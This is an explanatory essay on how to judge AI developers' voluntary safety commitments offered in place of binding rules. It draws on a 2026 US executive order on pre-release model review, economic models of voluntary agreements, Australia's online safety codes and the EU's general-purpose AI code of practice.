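# How to judge voluntary AI safety commitments offered in place of binding rules

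## What does it mean for a voluntary commitment to take the place of a rule?

Companies that build advanced AI models often promise safety measures that the law does not require, such as testing a model before release, letting outsiders examine it, or holding it back if the tests go badly. Governments encourage such promises and sometimes broker them, as the White House did with seven companies in July 2023 and with six in September 2026. Where a government might otherwise have passed a law, the companies can argue against it by saying they already do what it would require. Somebody then has to judge whether the promise is good enough to justify going without the law.

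### The terms

A *voluntary commitment* is a developer's public promise to take a safety measure that no law requires. A *binding rule* is a requirement that a law or regulator sets, with a legal penalty for breach. The *displaced rule* is the binding rule that the commitment takes the place of. It may be a drafted bill, a measure that officials have threatened, or an existing power that a regulator could use. Sometimes the only evidence of it is a press report that officials were considering something, so nobody can say exactly what the public gave up.

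Many commitments are part of a *safety framework*, a developer's published policy on the risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold. The developer writes this policy itself and can change it unless a law provides otherwise.

A commitment's *reviewer* is the regulator, court, legislature, auditor or outside researcher who judges it. Reviewers' powers vary widely. A regulator can often demand documents, while a researcher has to rely on what the developer chose to publish. They all have to decide whether the commitment is *adequate*, meaning good enough, by a stated standard and against a stated baseline, to justify going without the displaced rule.

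Whether a commitment is adequate depends on the standard and the baseline used to judge it. Suppose a developer promises to have an outside team test each new model for its skill at breaking into computer systems. A reviewer whose standard is whether the promise addresses a real danger and is well designed to do so will probably approve it. A reviewer whose standard is whether break-ins will become less likely needs to know more, including how good the team is and whether the developer acts on bad results. The *baseline* is the situation with which the reviewer compares the results. If the developer did no such testing before, the promise is a clear gain. If it had hired the same team for the past two years, the promise changes nothing. Compared with a law that lets a regulator block a release, the promise is a step down. A claim that a commitment is adequate is incomplete unless it names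 both the standard and the baseline, because people who agree on every fact can still disagree if they use different ones.

### Three ways for a promise to replace a rule

In the loosest arrangement, *forbearance*, a government holds off on legislating because companies have promised to act safely. No statute governs the exchange and often no document records it, so people can dispute whether the promise is why the government held off. If the promise fails, the public has only existing general law, such as the criminal law on hacking. The government must then draft a rule from scratch, possibly during the emergency that the promise was meant to prevent.

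*Formal acceptance* requires a statute that gives a regulator the power to impose a rule and also permits it to accept a company's promise instead. Competition authorities do something similar when they close an investigation in return for undertakings from the company. If the promise fails, the regulator can still impose the rule, and some statutes also let it punish the breach. The public loses time and suffers any harm that occurred in the meantime.

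A promise can also serve as a *route to compliance* with an existing duty. For example, a developer that signs the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI can use it to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act. The promise replaces only the detail of the rule. A signatory that breaks the code loses a convenient form of proof, but it is still bound by the duty and subject to the penalty for breaching it.

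The same broken promise therefore harms the public far more under forbearance than under a route to compliance. A reviewer has reason to ask more of a promise when no binding rule backs it.

### An example of forbearance: the US order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that appeared able to find security flaws in the world's software. The Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve soon called an urgent meeting with the heads of Wall Street banks (O'Brien 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*). By May the press was reporting that the Trump administration was considering a mandatory review of AI models before release. A day after those reports, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI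 models*). OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated similar agreements dating from 2024. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which does the testing, had by then completed more than 40 assessments.

The mandatory review in those reports is the best candidate for the displaced rule, but no text of it ever became public. The scheme President Trump planned to sign on 21 May was voluntary, and he called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to begin. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, had telephoned him that morning. Sacks reportedly argued that AI companies were already cooperating with the government, that a federal review could slow them down against China, and that a voluntary scheme might one day become mandatory. Existing voluntary cooperation was thus used as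 an argument against a somewhat more formal version of the same cooperation.

Trump signed a revised order without ceremony on 2 June. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to do two things. They had to develop a classified process for measuring how capable a model is at cyber operations, with a threshold above which it counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross that threshold. The agencies also had to design, together with developers, a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

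- ask the government whether a model it is building falls in the covered class;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, which may come before the public release that many news reports used as the end point. By its own terms, the section cannot be read as authorising any mandatory licence or permit, and the order creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court. The order also doesn't specify what should happen if the review finds a model dangerous. The day before the cancelled ceremony, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that people familiar with the draft expected it to postpone that question.

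The administration did not replace a binding test with a voluntary one between May and June, although some coverage presented the signed order as a retreat from something much tougher. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reported that the abandoned draft "proposed a 90-day mandatory pre-release review period". But under the leaked draft, which appears in full in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, developers would have entered the window of up to 90 days voluntarily. The draft also contained the same clause against mandatory licensing as the signed order, word for word. CyberScoop had also heard from multiple sources that testing would be voluntary. A comparison by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), found two notable changes in the signed version: a shorter window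 and the addition of the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials to consult. If the administration ever seriously intended a binding test, it dropped the idea privately before the draft leaked.

### What is known of the August framework

A White House official confirmed at the start of August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 4 August officials went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. The guidelines reportedly exempt US companies' open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, according to Hess (2026) in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*.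 The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relayed reports from the news site Axios of secure hosting for models under review and limits on their use by the developer's own staff.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the complaint as concerning a framework that the White House could use to review advanced models. On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from the little-known site Bot Mutiny, gives the most detailed account of that reply. It draws on the government's own letter and index, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information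 on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal. The index lists a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. It also lists 28 records, nearly all of them emails, in which officials told AI developers which trusted partners had clearance for early access to a covered model. These date from 25 June to 17 September. The scheme was therefore in use, and it had begun before the framework was complete.

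Outsiders can learn little beyond that. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or even disclose that one took place, as CBS News noted in September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did volunteer that his company had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive". Officials had meanwhile told CAISI to stop publishing its own assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, so the public lost a source of information. The White House has defended the secrecy by saying that national security tests may contain classified information. That is a fair reason to hide the test questions, but a much weaker one to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria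 for passing, as a critic wrote in Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*.

The order fits the definition of a voluntary commitment only loosely, because it is an invitation. The commitments are made by the developers who accept it, some of whom may never have promised anything in public. Participation is also not entirely free of pressure. In June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals away from its new Fable 5 model, with 90 minutes to comply, and Anthropic disabled access. Mondaq's *License To Model* therefore puts "voluntary" in quotation marks and describes the framework as backed by the threat of immediate export controls. So the government can fall back on export controls if the promises fail, but they are a blunt tool, and no published text specifies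 what would trigger them.

Whether the arrangement is adequate depends heavily on what it is compared with. Up to 30 days of government access is a substantial gain over none, but a small gain over the CAISI agreements already in place. Frazier and Rozenshtein judged that the May draft would have extended those agreements "largely by bolting on a coordination function". The arrangement falls short of a mandatory review because a developer can decline. Reviewers outside the government also have almost no evidence about whether the reviews have made any model safer.

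### The general case for and against

The main case for voluntary commitments begins with speed. Federal agencies produced a review framework within about 60 days of the order, while bills to give CAISI a permanent legal basis had not advanced in Congress as of May. Developers also know their own models better and sooner than officials do. Anthropic restricted Mythos to a small group of partners in April, two months before the order. Promises are also easy to revise, whereas a statute that names particular tests could be out of date before a legislature amended it. The policy analyst Neil Chilson observed that six models came out in one recent three-month span. Supporters can add that the realistic alternative is often worse than a weak scheme. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that voluntary review has real drawbacks, but they argue that killing the May draft left government access dependent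 on back channels and terms set case by case, and made a panicked overreaction more likely after the first serious attack.

The main objection to voluntary commitments is that a company faces no consequences if it refuses or backs out. A developer that takes part in a review ships later than a rival that does not, which puts the more careful company at a disadvantage. Companies also have a large say in what their promises cover. They helped design the June framework, which concerns only cyber capabilities, although CAISI's own evaluations had also covered biological and chemical weapons. A promise can also make legislation seem less urgent and so harder to pass. The argument that Sacks reportedly made to the president shows how readily existing cooperation becomes a reason for doing nothing more. Many in the industry fear the opposite, that voluntary schemes will become mandatory. Sean Cooksey,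 a managing director at BGR, wrote that the June revision had not eased this fear. A legislature deciding whether to make the June scheme mandatory would want to see how the voluntary version had performed, but the government has so far published nothing that would show this.

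## What should the commitment be compared with?

Even with a full record of the reviews under the June scheme, a legislature would have to decide what to compare them with. Four baselines are plausible.

*Business as usual* is what the developer would have done with no promise and no new rule. *Additional effort* is any safety effort that the commitment adds to this. Past practice is an imperfect guide to business as usual. A company that tests its models carefully today might cut back next year when a rival pulls ahead, and a promise that prevents this adds effort even though nothing visibly changes. A company may also promise something its customers already insist on. A promise that adds no effort cannot justify going without a rule, so it makes sense to check for additional effort first. This check is easy to pass, since one extra safety test a year would be enough.

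*The rule as written* is the text of the displaced rule, assuming everyone fully complies. It is usually the hardest baseline to beat.

*The rule as enforced* is what developers would actually do under the rule, after lobbyists had influenced its text and a regulator with limited staff had tried to apply it. A law might require outside testing but send the results to an agency with nobody qualified to interpret them.

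The commitment can be compared with *the threat*, which is the binding rule as it would be enforced, weighted by its chance of passing. The economist Matthieu Glachant argues for this baseline when companies promise something to avoid a law. He points out in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (2004) that such companies sign because the agreement costs them less than the law would, though it may still be expensive. Comparing the agreement with doing nothing therefore leaves out the possible law that the public gave up.

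### How a threat produces a promise

Most of the theory comes from economists who studied pollution. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models a regulator that negotiates with a polluting firm over how much pollution the firm will cut. If the talks fail, a law follows with a fixed probability that neither side can influence. Their 1997 working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, shows that with a single firm there is always some agreement that leaves both sides better off. The firm generally cuts more when the law is more likely. If the law is likely enough, the cut can reach the level that is best for society, although the model doesn't guarantee it.

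With several firms, each can hope that the others will do enough to hold off the law, which makes an agreement less likely. But Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that faces an emissions tax unless it meets a joint target. They found that some firms still have reason to take part while the rest free-ride.

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how firms can prevent a law without negotiating. Consumers would like the law, but organising a political campaign is costly, so firms can head off the campaign by restraining themselves until consumers have too little left to gain from it. The paper also offers some evidence that firms act strategically, as the model assumes. Firms cut their toxic releases as membership of conservation groups grew, and the paper treats that growth as a sign of a rising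 threat of regulation.

Whether a firm negotiated its commitment with a regulator matters to a reviewer, because a regulator can press for more during negotiations. A firm that acts alone has to do only enough to make a campaign for binding rules not worth running.

In both models, the promise depends on the threat, which may help explain the poor reputation of voluntary schemes. The OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* (2003), a review of case studies, concluded that the environmental effectiveness of such schemes was often questionable and their economic efficiency generally low. It also argued that many would perform better if companies faced a real threat of other policy instruments for missing their targets. Governments may turn to voluntary schemes when they can't make such a threat. Lyon's *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000)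 suggests that some public schemes are weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out a tax.

### A worked example

Suppose a proposed rule would require an AI developer to make 10 units of safety effort. Making *a* units costs the developer *a*², so each unit costs more than the one before. One unit costs 1, and ten units cost 100. The rule has a 30% chance of passing, and without it the developer would make no safety effort.

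The rule's expected cost to the developer is 30% of 100, or 30. The developer will therefore accept any promise that costs it up to 30 to remove the threat, so the largest promise it will make is √30, or about 5.5 units. Without a promise, the public can expect 30% of 10 units, or 3 units. The largest promise is therefore about 2.5 units better than the threat and 4.5 units worse than the rule.

That assumes the developer keeps its word. A promise of 5.5 units is worth more than 3 only if the developer is more than about 55% likely to keep it. At even odds the promise is worth 2.7 units, and the public would have done better to keep the threat.

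The figures change with the rule's chance of passing:

| Chance that the rule passes | Largest promise the developer will make | Expected effort without a promise | Chance of keeping the promise needed to beat the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2 units | 1 unit | 32% |
| 30% | 5.5 units | 3 units | 55% |
| 60% | 7.7 units | 6 units | 77% |
| 90% | 9.5 units | 9 units | 95% |

The more likely a binding rule is, the more a developer will promise in its place. But the public also gives up more by accepting that promise, so it needs to be more confident that the developer will keep it.

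The promise is better than the threat in this example because the last few units cost the most. If every unit cost 10, a developer willing to spend 30 would promise 3 units, and the public would gain nothing by taking the promise over the threat. High set-up costs would leave the public worse off. Suppose it cost 40 to assemble a testing team and 6 for each unit after that. The rule would still cost 100 in total, but 30 would not cover the team, so the developer would promise nothing. The costs of some safety work probably look more like this than like the smooth curve in the example.

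The 5.5 units are also a ceiling, which the developer reaches only if someone pressures it to. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, worked out the smallest promise that would prevent a campaign for a rule. In their model, an advocacy group must pay a fixed cost to campaign, and it does so only if its expected gain is larger than that cost. The expected gain is the rule's chance of passing multiplied by the gap between the rule and what the industry already does. Suppose, in the example, that the group values 2.4 units of safety at exactly the cost of a campaign. A promise of 2 units leaves a gap of 8, and 30% of 8 is 2.4, so the group doesn't campaign. The developer has then forestalled the rule with 2 units, although the threat alone was worth 3.

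Lyon and Maxwell also found that a stronger threat does not always produce a larger promise. If a campaign costs the group only 1 unit, the developer in the example behaves as follows:

- At a 15% chance of passing, 3.3 units are enough to prevent a campaign, and the developer finds that worth paying.
- At 30% it would need 6.7 units, more than the 5.5 it is willing to pay for, so it promises nothing and takes its chances with the rule.
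- At 80% it would need about 8.8 units, and it pays, because the rule is now so likely.

Uncertainty about the group's campaign costs can raise or lower what the industry promises. In simulations with a rule set at 0.5 units, more uncertainty raised the industry's effort from 0.32 to 0.37 when campaigning was expensive, and lowered it from 0.45 to 0.39 when campaigning was cheap. The size of the promise is therefore poor evidence of how close a rule was to being adopted.

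### What the example takes for granted

The example assumes that the developer would obey the rule. Suppose instead that enforcement is weak enough for the developer to get away with 5 units. The rule's expected cost falls to 30% of 25, or 7.5, and the largest promise falls to 2.7 units. The threat also falls, to 1.5 units, which is still less than the promise. But a developer that expects a weak regulator will offer about half as much as one that expects a strict regulator.

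The result is different if the developer would also spend heavily on resisting the rule. Suppose that under the rule it would make 5 units of effort at a cost of 25, and spend another 75 on lobbyists, lawyers and fines. The rule again costs it 100, so it will again promise up to 5.5 units. That is more than the rule would deliver as enforced, but less than it requires as written. Glachant reached a similar result with a legislature that a polluter can lobby. If the polluter is certain to keep its agreement, some agreement always improves on the law the legislature would have passed, because the polluter can use what it saves on lobbying to cut pollution. The agreement still falls short of the ideal law.

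The example also assumes that signing ends the rule's chance of passing. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) distinguishes negotiated agreements, in which the regulator undertakes not to make further rules, from action a company takes on its own, which brings no such undertaking. Suppose that signing only lowers the rule's chance of passing from 30% to 20%, and that promised effort counts towards the rule if it does pass. The developer will then promise only about 3.5 units, since it may still have to bear the cost of the full rule. The public can expect 4.8 units if the developer keeps its word, and 2 units if it doesn't, because the rule still has a 20% chance of passing. The promise beats the original threat as long as the developer has at least a 35% chance of keeping it, compared with 55% before, so the public takes much less risk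 even though the promise is smaller. If signing did not affect the rule's chances at all, the developer would have no reason to promise anything.

Finally, the figure of 5.5 units is based on the assumption that a developer that signs intends to keep its promise. Glachant drops this assumption because the agreements he studied were almost never legally binding. If a company breaks one, the only penalty is that the regulator goes back to the legislature, and the company bears the resulting cost later. A company therefore keeps its promise only if doing so costs less than the present value of that later penalty. If the developer in the example gives a later cost 80% of the weight of a present one, the largest promise it will keep is 4.9 units. At 50% it is 3.9 units, and below 30% it is less than the 3 units that the threat was worth.

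In Glachant's model, a company will still sign an agreement of any size, because even a broken promise delays the law. An ambitious promise is therefore no sign that the company intends to keep it. AI developers may well give later costs little weight, since a developer that falls behind now may not recover. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, an essay written at the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit, Wildeford describes the pressure on them as a prisoner's dilemma in which all would gain if everyone were careful, but a company that cuts corners while the others do not can take their market.

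### Do promises forestall legislation?

Researchers disagree about whether voluntary commitments make a law less likely. Fleckinger and Glachant give a reason to think they do, even where nobody has struck a deal. In their model, getting a law passed takes effort, because the regulator has to gather evidence and answer fears about competitiveness. The more a company already does voluntarily, the less there is to gain from a law, so the regulator tries less hard and the law is less likely to pass. David Sacks's reported argument against the May draft followed much the same reasoning.

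In the model, early voluntary effort leaves society better off if the regulator can only legislate, but worse off if the regulator goes on to negotiate an agreement, because the company enters the talks under a weaker threat. When Fleckinger and Glachant instead let the regulator influence how strict the law is, rather than how likely it is, early effort made no difference to welfare. Still, AI developers had published safety frameworks and signed testing agreements well before the talks over the June order, and that is the sequence that leaves society worse off in the model.

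Wildeford takes the opposite view, that voluntary commitments are a normal stage on the way to law. Airlines adopted safety practices through their trade associations, and those practices later became the foundation of federal aviation rules. Companies that try out a measure show legislators that it can work. Commitments can also matter in court without a new statute, because judges deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. A practice that most developers adopt can therefore become the standard for all developers. But Wildeford doubts there is enough time for this process with AI, and he thinks commitments restrain companies only while governments and the public are watching.

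A promise could weaken the case for a bill this year and supply the text of a better one in five years. That would be a reasonable trade if the hazard develops slowly, but a bad one if serious harm comes before the better bill. The optimistic view also has a problem, because the threat models assume that a developer makes a promise to avoid a rule, and such a developer would have less reason to make one it expected to become law. Developers do have other motives, such as reputation, but their conduct after signing can indicate what they want from the promise. A developer that cites its promise as a reason to vote against a bill is using it to forestall legislation, unlike one that asks the legislature to apply the same terms to everybody.

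### Which baseline suits which reviewer?

A campaign group or an outside researcher can take the chance that a rule will pass as given, so their natural baseline is the rule discounted by that chance. A legislature, however, largely decides whether the rule passes. If the majority counts a rule at 30% of its value because it has a 30% chance of passing, it is discounting the rule for its own reluctance to vote for it. It would do better to compare the commitment with the whole rule, as a regulator would really enforce it. The same applies to a regulator that already has the power to impose the rule.

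Using the threat as the baseline also rewards lobbying. Suppose the developer in the example spends money to cut the rule's chance of passing from 30% to 10%. The largest promise it will make falls from 5.5 units to 3.2. Yet the smaller promise looks better, because it is worth more than three times the threat, while the larger one was worth less than twice the threat. A reviewer can guard against this by estimating the chance the rule had before the developer began lobbying against it.

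### Can anyone know what the rule would have been?

Three of the four baselines depend on a rule that nobody enacted. A sceptic can object that reviewers have to guess the rule's final text, its enforcement and its chances of passing, so they can imagine whichever rule gives the verdict they want. This objection is strong where the only evidence about the rule is a press report, as with the mandatory review reported in May 2026.

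Often there is better evidence, such as the text of a draft or a bill, which a reviewer can compare with the promise clause by clause. The US Senate bill blocked in September 2026 is one example. A foreign law such as the EU's AI Act can be compared in the same way, and over time it will also have an enforcement record. Both kinds of evidence need some correction. A bill is probably stricter than the law it would have become, since companies lobby to weaken bills before they pass. A foreign law comes from different politics and relies on a different regulator. The chance of passing is the hardest to estimate, because the estimate rests on vote counts and forecasts.

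But a rough estimate is often enough. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is an 80% chance that the developer will keep its promise of 5.5 units. The promise is then worth 4.4 units, and it beats the threat unless the rule had more than a 44% chance of passing. A reviewer who can't say whether that chance was 10% or 30% can still conclude that the promise is better. If the chance might have been anywhere between 30% and 60%, nobody has shown that the promise is better.

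Real cases are harder than this arithmetic suggests, because safety measures have no common unit. A reviewer who compares a promise of outside testing with a bill that lets a regulator block a release has to judge how much the power to block is worth. Comparing the promise with business as usual also requires guesswork, since what a developer would have done without its promise is just as hypothetical as a law that never passed.

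## Is it enough that a commitment serves the right purpose?

The baseline determines what a reviewer compares a commitment with, but the reviewer must still decide how much to require of it. Under a *purpose standard*, the reviewer considers what the commitment is meant to achieve and whether its design suits that aim. Under an *effectiveness standard*, the reviewer considers whether it reduces the risk, or is likely enough to do so. Reviewers can also choose a standard between these two. Any of these standards could be applied to a one-sentence promise such as "We will test models for help with biological weapons before release."

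### Five standards, from weakest to strongest

A *stated aim* is the least that a reviewer can ask for. The promise has to address a real danger, which the reviewer can check from its text alone. The sample promise passes, but it would still pass if the developer's whole test consisted of typing one question into a chat window.

To judge whether a commitment has a *suitable design*, a reviewer needs to see the test plan. The plan should show which tasks the testers set, whether they know enough biology to judge the answers, whether they also test the model with its safeguards switched off, and how long before release they start. The sample promise falls short on this criterion because it doesn't commit the developer to act on the results. A developer could find that a model gives serious help with a weapon and release it the next day without breaking the promise.

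*Coverage* means the promise includes every duty the displaced rule would impose. To check this, the reviewer needs the rule's text or the best available draft. Suppose the rule copied the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The sample promise covers only part of the duty to evaluate, and for only one danger. The European Commission's list of dangers also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

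Under an *equal result* standard, the promise must be likely to reduce the risk at least as much as the rule would, so a reviewer has to forecast the effects of both. Suppose the developer knows its models well enough that its own tests would catch 80% of dangerous ones, but it would fix or hold back only 60% of those it caught. The promise would then stop 48% of dangerous models. If a regulator's cruder tests caught 60% and the regulator blocked 90% of those, the rule would stop 54%, more than the promise despite the weaker tests. To estimate such figures, the reviewer could check whether the developer's testers recognise a model already known to be dangerous, and look at what the developer did after earlier bad results. The reviewer would need similar evidence about the regulator.

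A *demonstrated result* requires evidence from after the promise took effect. For the sample promise, that means records showing that the developer tested the version it released, what the tests found and what the developer changed as a result. It also means an independent attempt to get the released model to help with weapons, and some comparison with what would have happened without the promise. Because none of this can exist on the day a developer signs, a legislature that required a demonstrated result from the start could never accept a new promise, though it could use this standard to decide whether to renew one.

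A stated aim and a suitable design are purpose standards, while an equal result and a demonstrated result are effectiveness standards. Coverage falls between the two because it tests the text strictly, but a commitment can include every duty in a rule and still achieve little if nobody carries them out. A developer might also match the rule's result without covering its text, by leaving out one duty but doing far more than the rule requires on another.

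### How vague words weaken a standard

A more elaborate version of the sample promise might read: "We will conduct appropriate tests for biological risks, apply robust safeguards and share our findings with outside experts where feasible." This is still a purpose standard, which requires only a sincere and sensible effort. The word "robust" seems to guarantee that the safeguards will work, but the promise sets no level for them to reach. If an outside researcher got past them in an afternoon, the developer could answer that "robust" never meant unbreakable, and a reviewer could not use the text to show that the safeguards fell short.

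The word "appropriate" has the same effect on the choice of tests. "Where feasible" goes further, because it can remove the duty altogether. A company racing its rivals may well consider any step infeasible if it would delay a release.

Such words do leave room for better tests as they appear, which is why laws use them too. The important questions are who decides what they mean and who has to prove that they apply. A regulator or a court makes the final decision under a law, but the developer makes it under a bare promise.

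A drafter can also tie a vague word to a result. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned AI systems that foreseeably generate realistic sexual images of people without their consent, unless the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent it. According to the law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), the Act's recitals, which explain its articles, describe adequate measures as state of the art and able to "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the likelihood" of such images. "Sufficiently" is still vague, but "demonstrably" means that a provider needs evidence. The firm expects that a provider relying only on its terms of use would struggle to show that its measures were adequate.

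A developer could make the sample promise precise in the same way, by promising not to release a model if an outside team of biologists, given 200 hours, can get it to provide weapons help that they could not find elsewhere. The 200-hour limit would be somewhat arbitrary, but a reviewer could tell whether the developer had kept the promise.

### The case for judging purpose alone

The best argument for purpose standards is that the science of AI risk is too young to support anything stricter. The harms that matter most are rare, so a clean record is weak evidence that a safety measure works. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year without the measure and 0.5% with it. The measure halves the risk, but the chance of ten years without a catastrophe only rises from about 90% to 95%, so nobody could tell from those ten years whether it worked.

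Indirect evidence can be ambiguous. If a model does badly on a test of biological knowledge, it may be harmless, or the testers may have failed to draw out what it can do. A reviewer who demanded proof of results would therefore have to reject every promise, including good ones, or settle for whatever developers can easily measure, which would lead developers to improve their scores instead of reducing the danger. Judging a commitment by its aim and design at least lets developers change their methods as knowledge improves.

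This argument is right about catastrophes, but much less so about the steps meant to prevent them. A reviewer can check whether the developer ran its tests, whether its testers spot a dangerous model planted among safe ones, how long its safeguards hold out against skilled attackers, and whether a bad result has ever delayed a release. A commitment that does badly on all of these is unlikely to prevent a catastrophe.

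The argument also doesn't justify giving up a rule in exchange for a promise. If nobody can tell whether the promise works, that is only a reason not to reject it out of hand. Nobody may be able to measure the rule's results either, but a rule usually gives someone the power to demand information and to order changes when the evidence improves, which matters most when little is known. This advantage isn't decisive, because rules that turn out badly can be hard to repeal. Still, it suggests that a purpose standard is a reasonable basis for accepting a promise for a fixed period, provided the developer produces evidence in the meantime, but a poor basis for giving up a rule permanently.

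### Australia's refusal of two industry codes

Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 is a working example of formal acceptance. The eSafety Commissioner must first ask industry bodies to draft a code. She can make the code enforceable by registering it, but only if she is satisfied that it provides "appropriate community safeguards". If she isn't, she can write a binding standard instead. The Commissioner's *eSafety statement regarding industry codes and standards* describes this sequence.

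The Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, read the word "appropriate" as requiring more than the right purpose. In April 2022 she asked for codes dealing with child sexual abuse material, terrorist material and other seriously harmful content. The industry submitted codes for eight sectors that November. In 2023 she registered five of them and refused two. She delayed a decision on the search engine code because it did not adequately account for generative AI, and registered a new draft that September, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Significant online safety milestone reached as Australia's world-leading industry codes commence*.

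One of the refused codes covered "designated internet services", a broad class that includes most websites and apps as well as online file and photo storage. It required the riskiest services to detect known child sexual abuse material, meaning material that specialists have already identified and verified, but did not extend this duty to storage services. Yet the eSafety Commissioner's *Summary of Reasons* (2023) cites research showing that offenders abused image hosts and storage sites more often than other types of website to distribute such images. The industry associations said they could not agree to the duty because of privacy concerns and differences between services. The Commissioner answered that companies, including some major storage services, already widely use hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprints of files without reviewing their content.

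The Commissioner's other main objection was that the code required storage services to have systems for dealing with users who broke their rules, but excused a service from enforcing those rules if it considered itself not capable of reviewing the material. She feared that companies would judge their capability by how their services currently worked, and would not make technically feasible design changes. Even a service that could not inspect files could still make enquiries or send warnings. She concluded that requirements to have policies are "not effective without a requirement to apply a policy or implement that process".

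The other refused code covered email, messaging, dating and gaming services. The eSafety Commissioner had already criticised an earlier draft in a February letter, *Invitation to respond and/or submit amended draft code* (2023). She wrote that she had closely considered whether its measures were effective and enforceable. The draft did not require encrypted services to act on breaches of their own policies. It also fell short of voluntary principles against child abuse that Apple, Google, Match Group, Meta and Microsoft, among others, had endorsed since 2020. The industry was therefore offering less in an enforceable code than its largest companies had already promised in an unenforceable document, which suggests that companies promise more freely when nobody can hold them to it.

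The eSafety Commissioner's test was closest to coverage. The rule that the codes would displace had not been written yet, so she compared them with the list of matters in her original request and the minimum measures in her February letters. She did not ask for figures showing that a code would remove as much material as a binding standard, but she did ask whether companies would have to act on each measure, which is more than a purpose standard requires. The social media code, which she accepted, requires higher-risk services to detect and remove known abuse images, according to her *Statement on end-to-end encryption and draft industry standards*.

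She also adjusted her demands to the state of the technology. She insisted that companies detect known abuse images. Many tools for finding new, previously unidentified images had not been effectively tested at scale, so she asked companies to invest in better ones. A reviewer of AI commitments could likewise ask for firm results where tests are reliable and for research where they are not.

The binding standards were due to take effect on 22 December 2024, almost 19 months after the refusal and 32 months after the first request. They also contain qualifying words. Under the messaging standard, higher-risk services must use "appropriate" systems to detect and remove known abuse material, and must take other action where that is not "technically feasible or reasonably practicable", according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Fact sheet* (2024). But under the draft standards, a company seeking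 an exemption had to demonstrate that detection was infeasible, according to iTnews' *eSafety lays out industry standards enforcing online message and file scans*. Feasibility depended on whether the cost was reasonable given the risk to users. The Commissioner also said that the standards would not require companies to build weaknesses into encrypted services. The standards were therefore stricter than the codes they replaced, but not as strict as a critic of the codes might have hoped.

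### The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, the versatile kind behind chatbots and AI agents. Article 53 requires all such providers to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds safety duties for the most advanced models. Article 56 provides for the code of practice, which companies can use to comply with both articles.

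As it stood in August 2025, Article 56 gave two tasks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and to a board of member state representatives. They had to assess whether the code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and publish their view of its adequacy. They also had to monitor regularly whether the companies that signed were achieving its objectives. The assessment is a test of coverage, while the monitoring comes closer to a test of demonstrated results. If the AI Office found the code inadequate, or if no code was ready in time, the Commission could set common rules for carrying out the duties through an implementing act, a binding measure that doesn't need a vote in the European Parliament.

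Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). It came out on 10 July 2025 and has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is much more detailed than the sample promise about biological weapons. Companies must evaluate their models with methods such as red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. The evaluations must be reproducible, and companies must use the results when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*.

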